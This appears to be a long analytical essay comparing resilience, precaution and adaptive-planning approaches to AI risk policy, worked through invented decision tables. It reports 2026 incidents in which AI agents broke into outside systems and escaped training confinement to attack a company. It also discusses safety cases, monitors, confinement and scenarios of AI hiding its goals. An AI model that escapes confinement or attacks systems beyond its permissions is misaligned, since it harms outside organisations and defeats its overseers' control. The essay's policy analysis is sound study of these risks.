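Narayanan and Kapoor call the uncertainty about nuclear war stochastic, meaning that it comes from chance. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could potentially show whether it is. Their speculative risks include catastrophic misalignment, a disaster in which an advanced AI system acts against the intentions of its developers and users. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible", the owner would stop using it long before giving it control of anything important.

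Events in 2026 weaken this argument. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to companies and governments in the United States and Australia. Common Dreams reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face over several days before the company raised the alarm. These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor were counting on early tests to catch failures with little harm, and these failures reached outside systems before anyone had decided to trust the agents with important work.

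The asteroid example can also support early action. Astronomers settled YR4's course years before 2032. If they had expected an answer only a week before the possible impact, governments would have had to decide whether to build a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid while the estimate was still 2 percent. Knowing that the true risk might be zero would not have helped them much. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to speculative risks by funding research that would reduce the uncertainty. That may not be enough if the research produces an answer too late to act on, and nobody knows whether it will come in time for misalignment.

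### What a resilience programme contains

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", a definition they take from Marchant and Stevens, two scholars of technology governance. Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other approaches. Risk analysis and precaution both require people to recognise a danger before the technology is in use. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, which is difficult when nobody can prove the cause. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens. The system may change a great deal, as long as it keeps its main functions. A hospital that keeps treating patients during a cyberattack by using paper records is resilient in this sense.

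Narayanan and Kapoor divide the measures for AI into four groups:

1. Protecting society's foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets, which face many shocks besides AI.
2. Building the knowledge and institutions that other measures need, for example through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.
3. Direct protection that would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.
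4. Spreading AI and its oversight widely, through competition, open release of models, access for defenders and several regulators in place of one.

They admit that the measures in the last group could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the rest, and there are signs of this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on societal resilience, and its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned of catastrophic risks.

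Many of these defences operate outside the AI model, where an attack reaches its target, because harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. A criminal who wants to trick an employee may ask for a summary of her public posts and then for a persuasive email, and a marketing team may ask for the same things. Nothing in the requests shows how the criminal will combine the results. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack no matter who or what wrote the message.

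The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. Someone who gets instructions from an AI system still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products, and governments can track access to dangerous materials. These checks also catch people who found their instructions elsewhere.

But a defence that works whatever the source of an attack may not work against every form of attack. An email filter does not stop a criminal who breaks in through a faulty server, and screening orders does not stop someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory. Backups come closer to covering unknown forms of harm, because a hospital needs to restore its records however it lost them.

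Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, has more faith in safeguards on the model itself. He told the Harvard Gazette that developers who control all access to a model can combine safety training, filters and user monitoring. He thinks it is then not particularly hard to make the model very secure against misuse. He is much less hopeful about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can choose the least protected model that meets their needs, so downstream defences would still matter even if the leading companies protected their own models well.

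### The Mila guide

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers developed with support from Mila, is less critical of forecasting. According to Régis and colleagues, the guide recommends that policymakers stop focusing solely on predicting probabilities and impacts. Its three aims are to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and preserve the capacity to adapt as knowledge changes.

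A hospital could reduce its vulnerability by replacing software that its maker no longer repairs. It could limit the spread of harm by keeping patient records and payroll on separate networks, so that a break-in to one does not expose the other. It could also avoid a ten-year contract with a single AI supplier, because such a contract would make it hard to respond to new evidence about that supplier's products. The hospital can do all this without knowing who will attack it or how. It does need to know how its own systems connect, but that is usually easier to find out.

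Régis and colleagues think AI policy can learn a lot from other fields. Disaster planning is a useful example because planners often treat risk as a combination of a hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. A city can't prevent an earthquake, but it can decide where to build and how strong the buildings must be. The comparison is limited because people create the hazard when they build and release an AI system, and they can choose not to.

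### Why restriction may be brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their case against restriction more fully in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention. Such an intervention restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

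Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such restrictions would work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to make or obtain. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models are, by their estimate, only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models too, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and keep adding controls as training became cheaper. If it relied on restriction alone, one technical breakthrough could leave society with no defence against the capability.

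Kapoor and Narayanan draw a comparison with tools that automatically search software for flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had an advantage because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies unless someone invests in protecting them.

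Restrictions that gain only a few months could still help a hospital that uses the time to repair its systems. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues treat adaptation as a complement to controls on what developers build and how it spreads. They agree that such controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses as well as bad ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They disagree with supporters of restriction partly about how long it can last and what governments would do in the meantime.

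### General defences on the invented table

Narayanan and Kapoor's principles count against restricting release, one of the four responses in the decision table, because the harm is only expected and the burden would fall on a developer who has not attacked anyone. Of the other three responses, general defences have the smallest loss if harm takes an unforeseen form, at 46 compared with 51 for the plan and 100 for waiting.

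Restriction would have lost only 40 units in that future. Choosing general defences over restriction therefore adds 6 units of loss if the harm is unforeseen and 11 if it takes the foreseen form, but reduces the loss by 17 if no harm comes.

The choice between general defences and the plan is less clear. General defences lose 5 more units than the plan if there is no harm, 6 more if the harm takes the foreseen form, and 5 fewer if it takes an unforeseen one. They have the lower expected loss only if the probability of unforeseen harm is above 50 percent. A government that picks them because they do best against unforeseen harm is implicitly giving that outcome a great deal of weight.

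But the table leaves out much of what general defences do. Hospitals also lose records to fires, faulty updates and ordinary criminals. If backups and repair crews prevented 7 units of such damage in each of the three futures, losses under general defences would be 6, 39 and 39 units, lower than under the plan in all three. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups of measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. If AI caused no harm, general defences would have to prevent 13 units of other damage to break even.

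Somebody also has to build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that people have long accused governments of massively underinvesting in protection against dangers such as pandemics. In their May 2026 essay, they call government policy on resilience "underwhelming" and partly blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of organisations have to improve their security, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety research.

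Suppose that, if the government chooses general defences, there is a one-in-ten chance that it never builds them and an attack causes the full loss of 100. The average loss from an unforeseen attack in the table then rises from 46 to 51.4, slightly more than under the plan, assuming the government would carry out the plan.

### New capabilities and permanent losses

The 2026 essay responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's slow effect on jobs but not about its dangers. In their summary, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it poses emergent risks that even its developers do not know about. He thinks this can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

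Surprises of this kind complicate both restriction and resilience. A government cannot ban an ability that nobody has noticed, so broad defences look more attractive. But defenders need time to adjust to a new ability, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Thompson's argument is therefore a good reason to test models carefully before release and to delay one if the tests reveal something unexpected. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to part of this, since they regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare.

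Resilience helps least when people cannot recover from the harm. Restoring a hospital's records from backups does not help patients who died while its systems were down, and a large enough disaster may leave nobody to make repairs. Downstream measures that stop an attack before it does damage, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials, can still help, but they offer less protection against an AI system that has escaped human control and can find ways around them.

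Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such a system. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they predict that people and organisations will stay in control of advanced AI. They describe this prediction as their median expectation and have not tried to put a probability on it. It supports their advice to spread powerful AI widely, which they concede could backfire if they are wrong.

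## The case for precaution against the worst outcome

Supporters of precaution want governments to plan for the possibility that optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. They argue that if people could not recover from a mistake, governments should protect against the harm before anyone has shown that it is real or likely. Supporters disagree about how much protection this argument justifies.

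### Weak and strong forms

Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary approach in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, states facing a threat of serious or permanent environmental damage should not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay protective measures that are worth their cost. According to GDRC's commentary, *The Rio Declaration*, this was the first time governments had codified the approach worldwide.

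Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a weak form of the precautionary principle because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. By the same reasoning, a minister could refuse to pay for hospital backups because they cost too much, but not merely because nobody has proved that AI will make attacks more common.

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people must take serious measures against any serious harm they cannot rule out. Some versions also shift the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scholars and activists wrote that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden.

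There are many versions between these, and critics complain that they are too vague to guide decisions, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) acknowledge in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and rejects the idea that anyone can rank precautionary principles from weak to strong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more damaging objection to the strong form. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that it forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks and so does every precaution. The decision table illustrates this if any loss above 35 counts as serious harm. All four responses, including restriction, could lead to such a loss, so a government that must avoid serious harm could not choose any of them.

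The philosopher Daniel Steel answers with a two-part requirement of proportionality. A version of the principle must not forbid the same precaution that it recommends, and among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the one that involves the least loss. The table below applies his idea to the four responses, using each one's loss in a harmless future as the measure.

| Largest acceptable loss (invented figures) | Responses that never exceed it | Least costly of these |
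|---|---|---|
| 60 | General defences, plan with triggers, restriction | Plan with triggers (8) |
| 50 | General defences, restriction | General defences (13) |
| 45 | Restriction | Restriction (30) |
| 35 | None | None |

Steel would reject a limit of 35 because no response can meet it. That gets the government out of Sunstein's trap, but its choice of response then depends on whether the limit is 45, 50 or 60, and no evidence about AI can settle how much loss people should accept.

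The government must also judge the side effects of a precaution as strictly as the original danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause in AI development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If that outcome is as plausible and as bad as the one a pause would prevent, a pause by one country fails Steel's test, though one that rival states also joined might pass.

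### Maximin on the invented table

Maximin is a more precise rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for decisions without probabilities. A decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the decision table, the largest possible loss is 100 for waiting, 51 for the plan with triggers, 46 for general defences and 40 for restriction, so an official who uses maximin restricts release.

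For each response, no outcome is worse than harm in an unforeseen form, so the official is acting as though an unforeseen attack were certain. By contrast, the expected-loss rule favored restriction only if the total probability of harm was above about 75 percent.

The choice also depends on a gap of six units between guessed figures. If general defences also prevented 7 units of everyday damage in every future, as in the previous section's example, their worst loss would fall from 46 to 39. An official using maximin, who considers only the worst case, would then choose them over restriction and so agree with Narayanan and Kapoor.

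Critics object that maximin ignores forgone benefits. An official using maximin would still choose restriction if its loss in the harmless future were 39 instead of 30. The official would also reject a new response that lost nothing in the first two futures and 41 in the third, because its worst loss would be one unit larger than restriction's.

A less extreme rule is to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this kind of thinking on the ground that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when they know the probabilities precisely. One simple version scores each response by a weighted average of its worst loss and its expected loss:

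score = w × worst loss + (1 − w) × expected loss

With the probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 from the earlier calculation, the plan with triggers has the lowest score as long as w is below about 46 percent. General defences are best between about 46 and 66 percent, and restriction is best only above about 66 percent. An official could therefore give the worst case much more weight than its probability justifies and still have no reason to restrict release.

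### When maximin is reasonable

Few philosophers recommend maximin for everyday decisions, since a person who followed it strictly would never cross a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner, who writes mainly about the ethics of climate change, limits it to situations that meet conditions he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
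2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic.

There are no reliable probabilities for the most extreme AI harms. Even after months of argument, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by a factor of about eight on the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor use this unreliability to argue against restrictions, but for Gardiner the lack of reliable probabilities is part of the case for basing decisions on the worst outcome.

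Even poor estimates can contain some information, though. An official may not know whether the chance of harm in the table is 5 or 40 percent but still be confident that it is below 75 percent. If she accepts the losses in the table, that is enough to show that restriction does not have the lowest expected loss. The condition is even harder to meet for ordinary cybercrime, where analysts can base their estimates on records of past attacks.

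The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists faster scientific discovery, new treatments for diseases and better defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of AI. A patient with an untreatable disease is unlikely to be indifferent to the prospect of new treatments.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that people could have most of the benefits without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. If that is right, the ban would give up fairly little. But nobody knows how much medical progress would depend on the systems it would cover. A narrow restriction, such as allowing only vetted defenders to use a model's hacking abilities, would meet Gardiner's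 condition more easily.

Whether the alternatives are unacceptable depends on the harm. Human extinction is unacceptable, and so is permanent loss of control over AI. OpenAI itself would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. The harms in the decision table are less clearly unacceptable. A government might regard a loss of 100 as intolerable, but losses of 46 and 51 differ only in degree from the 40 that restriction allows. Following Gardiner, the government could reject waiting, but it would then need another way to choose among the remaining three options.

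Restriction also has to secure the minimum outcome expected of it. If one developer holds back its model and a rival releases a similar one three months later, the worst outcome under restriction may be nearly as bad as under waiting. So Gardiner's conditions give some support to an international limit on superintelligence, if the limit could be enforced and less capable tools would provide most of the benefits. They give much less support to one government restricting one model because the model may help ordinary criminals.

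### Harm that nobody can reverse

Sunstein still supports some forms of precaution, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposes narrower principles for each kind of harm. When the worst case is catastrophic, regulators should consider it carefully even if they cannot put a reliable probability on it. They should buy protection much as people buy insurance, while still counting what it costs and what new dangers it creates. When harm is irreversible, they should pay something extra to keep their options open while they learn more.

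An invented example shows what keeping options open can be worth. Suppose an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release, would bring benefits of 20 units a year for five years, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it leads to a total loss of 600. The expected value of releasing it now is:

0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 600 = 30

If the developer waits a year for tests, it loses 20 units of benefit from a safe model. If the tests are certain to reveal any danger, the expected value rises to 0.90 × 80 = 72. If they reveal a danger only with probability q, and never raise a false alarm, it is:

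0.90 × 80 − 0.10 × (1 − q) × 600 = 12 + 60q

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 30 percent. This is a problem when the form of a harm is unknown, because testers are most likely to miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Sunstein also points out that a delay can itself cause irreversible losses. For example, patients may die while a useful model is on hold.

### Weitzman's result and far-fetched disasters

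In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, very unlikely disasters can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. He was writing about climate change, where scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They are unsure of both the average outcome and how widely outcomes spread around it. Allowing for uncertainty about the spread raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes and produces what statisticians call a fat tail, where the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

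Weitzman also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. For example, welfare might equal −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's level. A fall in consumption to a tenth of today's level would then lower welfare by 9 units, a fall to a hundredth would lower it by 99, and a fall to a thousandth would lower it by 999.

Suppose the probabilities of these falls are 1 percent, 0.2 percent and 0.04 percent, and that each further tenfold fall is a fifth as likely as the one before. The first three falls add about 0.09, 0.20 and 0.40 to the expected loss, and each further fall adds roughly twice as much as the last. The total has no limit, so the calculation would justify giving up almost anything for even a small reduction in the danger. With a thin tail, the probabilities would eventually shrink faster than the losses grew, and the total would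 be finite.

The total is also finite if losses have a maximum. In this example, it is about 0.79 if the maximum loss is 1,000 units and about 1.69 if the maximum is 10,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how bad people think the worst outcome is, which they cannot learn from data. The economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's assumptions imply that societies would pay unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks of total ruin, and no society behaves that way.

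One can reasonably argue that AI risk has a fat tail, because people have observed few serious AI failures and do not know how much worse future ones could be. But restrictions on AI may have a fat tail too, for example if a government used its control over AI to keep itself in power permanently. If the expected loss is unlimited both with and without restrictions, comparing the two does not show which is worse.

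Weitzman's result also makes it more important to decide which disasters count, because a sufficiently terrible disaster could dominate the calculation even if almost nobody believed it would happen. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to precaution in 2002. He argued that, for all anyone knows, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, for example if God punishes people who take precautions instead of following the evidence.

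Defenders of precaution exclude such cases by requiring a minimum of plausibility. Hopster, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle for situations in which cost-benefit analysis fails, says scholars seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility. Steel requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to the harm.

This standard deals with Manson's example, and AI-assisted cyberattacks easily meet it. Whether a permanent loss of human control meets it is less settled. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make some of the steps toward such a loss plausible, but they do not show that people would be unable to regain control.

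Steel's standard works less well for harms of unknown form. It would not have supported early precautions against CFCs, because nobody could describe how they might damage the ozone layer until scientists worked it out in the 1970s. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by applying the standard to a class of harm, such as serious cyberattacks, instead of to each form the harm could take. The standard also creates a sharp cutoff. A danger that just meets it can decide the whole policy, while one that just misses it counts for nothing, and well-informed people will disagree about whether a new danger meets it.

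### A ban until scientists agree

Precaution can also shift the burden of proof. Normally a government that wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, people who want to build superintelligence would have to show that it is safe. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

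That consensus seems hard to reach while the form of the harm is unknown. Engineers can test a system for failures they have identified, but passing those tests is weak evidence that it will avoid others. They would need a more general argument, for example that operators could always shut the system down whatever it was trying to do. The Statement also does not specify how many scientists must agree, or which ones. Disagreement is currently wide, as the survey by Saeri and colleagues showed.

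A supporter can accept all this and reply that superintelligence should stay banned as long as nobody can make the argument. The Statement at least allows the ban to end. Common Dreams describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, so no amount of evidence could end the ban without a new law.

The demand for public support is about consent rather than safety, since a popular technology can still be dangerous. It also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to limiting people's freedom because of disputed beliefs. The signatories could reply that developers should not expose the public to a disputed danger without asking first.

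Amodei would set the burden of proof differently for a complete halt and for each new model. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so a halt requires evidence of danger. For each new advanced model, he wants the law to require a risk assessment before training and to let the government block the model if it considers it unsafe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk through how they train and test their systems.

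### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, which others can challenge, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

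OpenAI regards full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines do not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The guidelines would require a developer to explain how it discourages bad behaviour during training, confines the model and monitors what the model does. These measures would help to different degrees against an unforeseen harm. The monitors have to catch known types of misbehaviour, so they may miss new ones. Confinement depends less on knowing what the model might do, because a model with no connection to the internet cannot attack an outside company, whatever its reasons. However, OpenAI's agents escaped confinement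 in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on confinement alone.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several steps for finding gaps in the argument. A second employee looks for weaknesses and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case. This plan is probably the most useful part when the form of harm is unknown, because the developer does not have to claim that its list is complete, though it does have to notice the new problem in time.

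OpenAI has also reversed the burden of proof for individual alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when monitors report a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The same reasoning underlies precautionary activation, in which a company applies the safeguards for a threshold because tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed it.

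Reversing the burden of proof leaves open how much proof is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Reviewers must therefore still judge how likely the failures are that the safety case does not list, and how much danger they will accept. Forecasters try to express these same judgements in numbers. At OpenAI, the reviewers with a veto are the company's own senior leaders, although auditors are supposed to have enough access to check the case.

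Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a standard that might be easier to check. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to the current tools that read a model's written reasoning. A developer could demonstrate such a tool without predicting every way a model might cause harm, but the developer would still need evidence that the tool works on behaviour nobody has seen before.

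## The case for strategic foresight and plans that adapt

Supporters of strategic foresight think officials spend too much effort trying to predict the future. They would rather officials look for a plan that would do acceptably well in most of the futures people can describe, and work out what they would notice first if it were failing.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces part of this approach to David Collingridge. His answer to the Collingridge dilemma was to prefer decisions that people can correct later, watch the effects closely and stay flexible.

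### From horizon scanning to triggers

Foresight work usually starts with horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change. A team in a health ministry might read security reports and talk to hospital technicians, looking for anything that current plans don't cover. One unusual security breach proves little, but it can prompt the team to ask a new question.

The team then builds scenarios from what it has found. The UK Government Office for Science published a recent set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), replacing its set from 2023. For the 2023 set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that seemed implausible or contradictory, and the experts voted for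 five of the remaining 13. In 2026 the office added job losses as a sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI progress | Main features in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Defenders mostly keep pace with attackers, and the economy gains little |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and attackers mostly outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Allies share safety standards, and people still supervise most tasks |
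| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI is generally safe but replaces many office workers |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI systems outperform experts, hide their goals and control critical systems |

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each factor. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. So a forecaster who correctly predicted slow progress would still not know whether hospitals would face a manageable problem or a serious one, because that depends more on who can get hold of the models.

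Officials can stress-test a policy, such as any of the four responses in the decision table, by asking how it would do in each scenario. Restricting one developer's release would achieve little in Open Frontier, because attackers could download something similar. A plan with triggers could fail in Take-Off, where AI systems that hide their goals might also keep the warning signs from appearing. General defences help in the first two scenarios, but backups are less useful if an AI system controls the machines that restore them. None of the four does well in every scenario, so a ministry might add another measure, such as regular practice in running a hospital without computers.

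The last tools are signposts and triggers. A signpost is an indicator that officials watch, such as the number of hospitals that lose their records each month. A trigger is the value of that indicator at which they start a prepared action.

The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a common starting point and write more detailed versions for their own work. It suggests asking, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" It gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any response by the British government so that departments can test their own policies. This makes the scenarios useful to many departments, but a minister can't work out from them how much to spend on each danger.

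### Robust decision-making

Reading and discussing five stories works for a simple policy. When many factors interact, people lose track of the consequences, and a computer can help. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts start from a policy and look for the conditions that would make it fail, whereas the usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it.

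They begin by listing the uncertainties, the levers (the available actions), the relations between actions and outcomes, and the measures of success. Here is a small invented example for the plan with triggers.

- **Uncertainties:** the damage A that a year of attacks would do if nobody responded, the share e of further damage that the plan's measures stop once they are running, and the delay d, in months, before they are running.
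- **Levers:** the plan with triggers, or general defences in its place.
- **Relations:** the damage is spread evenly over the year, and keeping the plan ready costs 8 units. General defences cost 13 units and let through 33 percent of the damage.
- **Measure of success:** the plan fails if it loses more than general defences would.

The two losses are:

plan = 8 + A × [1 − e × (1 − d/12)]

general defences = 13 + 0.33 × A

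When A is 100, the loss under general defences is 46, as in the decision table. If the plan's measures stop 80 percent of further damage, the table's losses of 40 and 51 under the plan correspond to delays of just under two months and about three and a half months. This reading is reasonable because officials would probably take longer to recognise an attack they had not imagined.

Next, the analysts test the policy against many futures. Suppose A can be 50, 100 or 200, the plan's measures can stop 70, 80 or 90 percent of further damage, and the delay can be one, three or six months. That makes 27 futures, nine for each delay. A real study might run thousands and use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common, but here the pattern is easy to see.

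| Delay in the original plan | Failures out of 9, original plan | Failures out of 9, revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 |
| 3 months | 5 | 2 |
| 6 months | 9 | 6 |

The original plan fails in 15 of the 27 futures, largely because of delay. It always fails when the delay is six months, whatever the size of the attacks. So the analysts revise the plan to require hospitals to report attacks within days and the government to sign contracts with repair crews in advance. If these changes halve every delay and raise the cost of readiness from 8 to 10, the revised plan fails in eight futures. In all eight, its measures stop no more than 80 percent of further damage, so the analysts could next try to make those measures more effective.

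The analysis is useful because it shows when the plan fails. Officials can improve the plan without first agreeing on how many attacks will come, and they can measure the delay by running a drill. The plan's failure in 15 of the 27 futures does not mean it has a 56 percent chance of failing, because the analysts chose the futures and could have made the plan look better by including more with short delays.

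### Minimax regret on the invented table

Officials still need a rule for choosing between policies. Minimax regret is one that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future. Officials using this rule choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

In the decision table, waiting has the lowest loss if no harm comes, at 0. Restriction has the lowest loss if harm does come, at 35 if the harm takes the foreseen form and 40 if it takes an unforeseen one. Subtracting the lowest loss for each outcome from an option's loss gives that option's regret.

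| Regret (invented figures) | No harm | Foreseen form | Unforeseen form | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and monitor | 0 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Build general defences | 13 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| Prepare a plan with triggers | 8 | 5 | 11 | **11** |
| Restrict release now | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The plan with triggers has the smallest maximum regret. It is not the best response in any of the three futures, but it is always close to the best. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts both the 30 units that restriction would waste if no harm came and the damage from doing too little.

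The plan wins by only two units, though, and small changes to the table can alter the choice.

| Change to the decision table | Wait | Defences | Plan | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 13 | **11** | 30 |
| The plan loses 54, not 51, to an unforeseen form | 65 | **13** | 14 | 30 |
| Restriction loses 10, not 30, if no harm comes | 65 | 13 | 11 | **10** |
| Defences also prevent 7 units of everyday damage | 65 | **6** | 12 | 30 |
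| The government could also ban all such models | 70 | **16** | 21 | 30 |

The figures show each option's largest regret, with the lowest in each row in bold. Changing one guessed value by three units is enough for general defences to replace the plan as the option with the lowest figure.

In the last row, the choice changes because of an option the government would never choose under this rule. Suppose a total ban would lose 60 units if no harm came, 35 against the foreseen form and 30 against an unforeseen one. Its largest regret is 60, which rules it out. But its loss of 30 is the lowest against an unforeseen form, so adding it to the list raises the plan's regret there from 11 to 21, and the government switches to general defences. Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw. It also lets an adviser who dislikes the plan manipulate the result by adding extreme proposals until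 another option wins.

So minimax regret is a poor way to make a final choice between close options. It is better at eliminating bad ones, such as waiting, which has a largest regret of at least 65 in every row. It also shows where to improve the plan, whose largest regret comes from an unforeseen attack. If the government halved the delays as in the revised plan above, the losses would be 10, 36 and 41.5, and the largest regret would fall to 10 and come from the harmless future instead.

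### Plans with several routes

A plan that does well across many futures can still fail in one its planners did not consider. Haasnoot and colleagues criticize both fixed "robust" plans and plans built on a single forecast for this. They recommend dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in which planners take some actions now and prepare others in case conditions change.

The central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets its objective. A flood wall reaches its tipping point when the sea is too high for it to give the required protection. Planners estimate when each action will reach that point in different scenarios. A rough date is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and not before 40". They then draw the actions as lines on a map like that of a metro system. Each line ends where its action stops working, and stations mark where a government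 could switch to another action.

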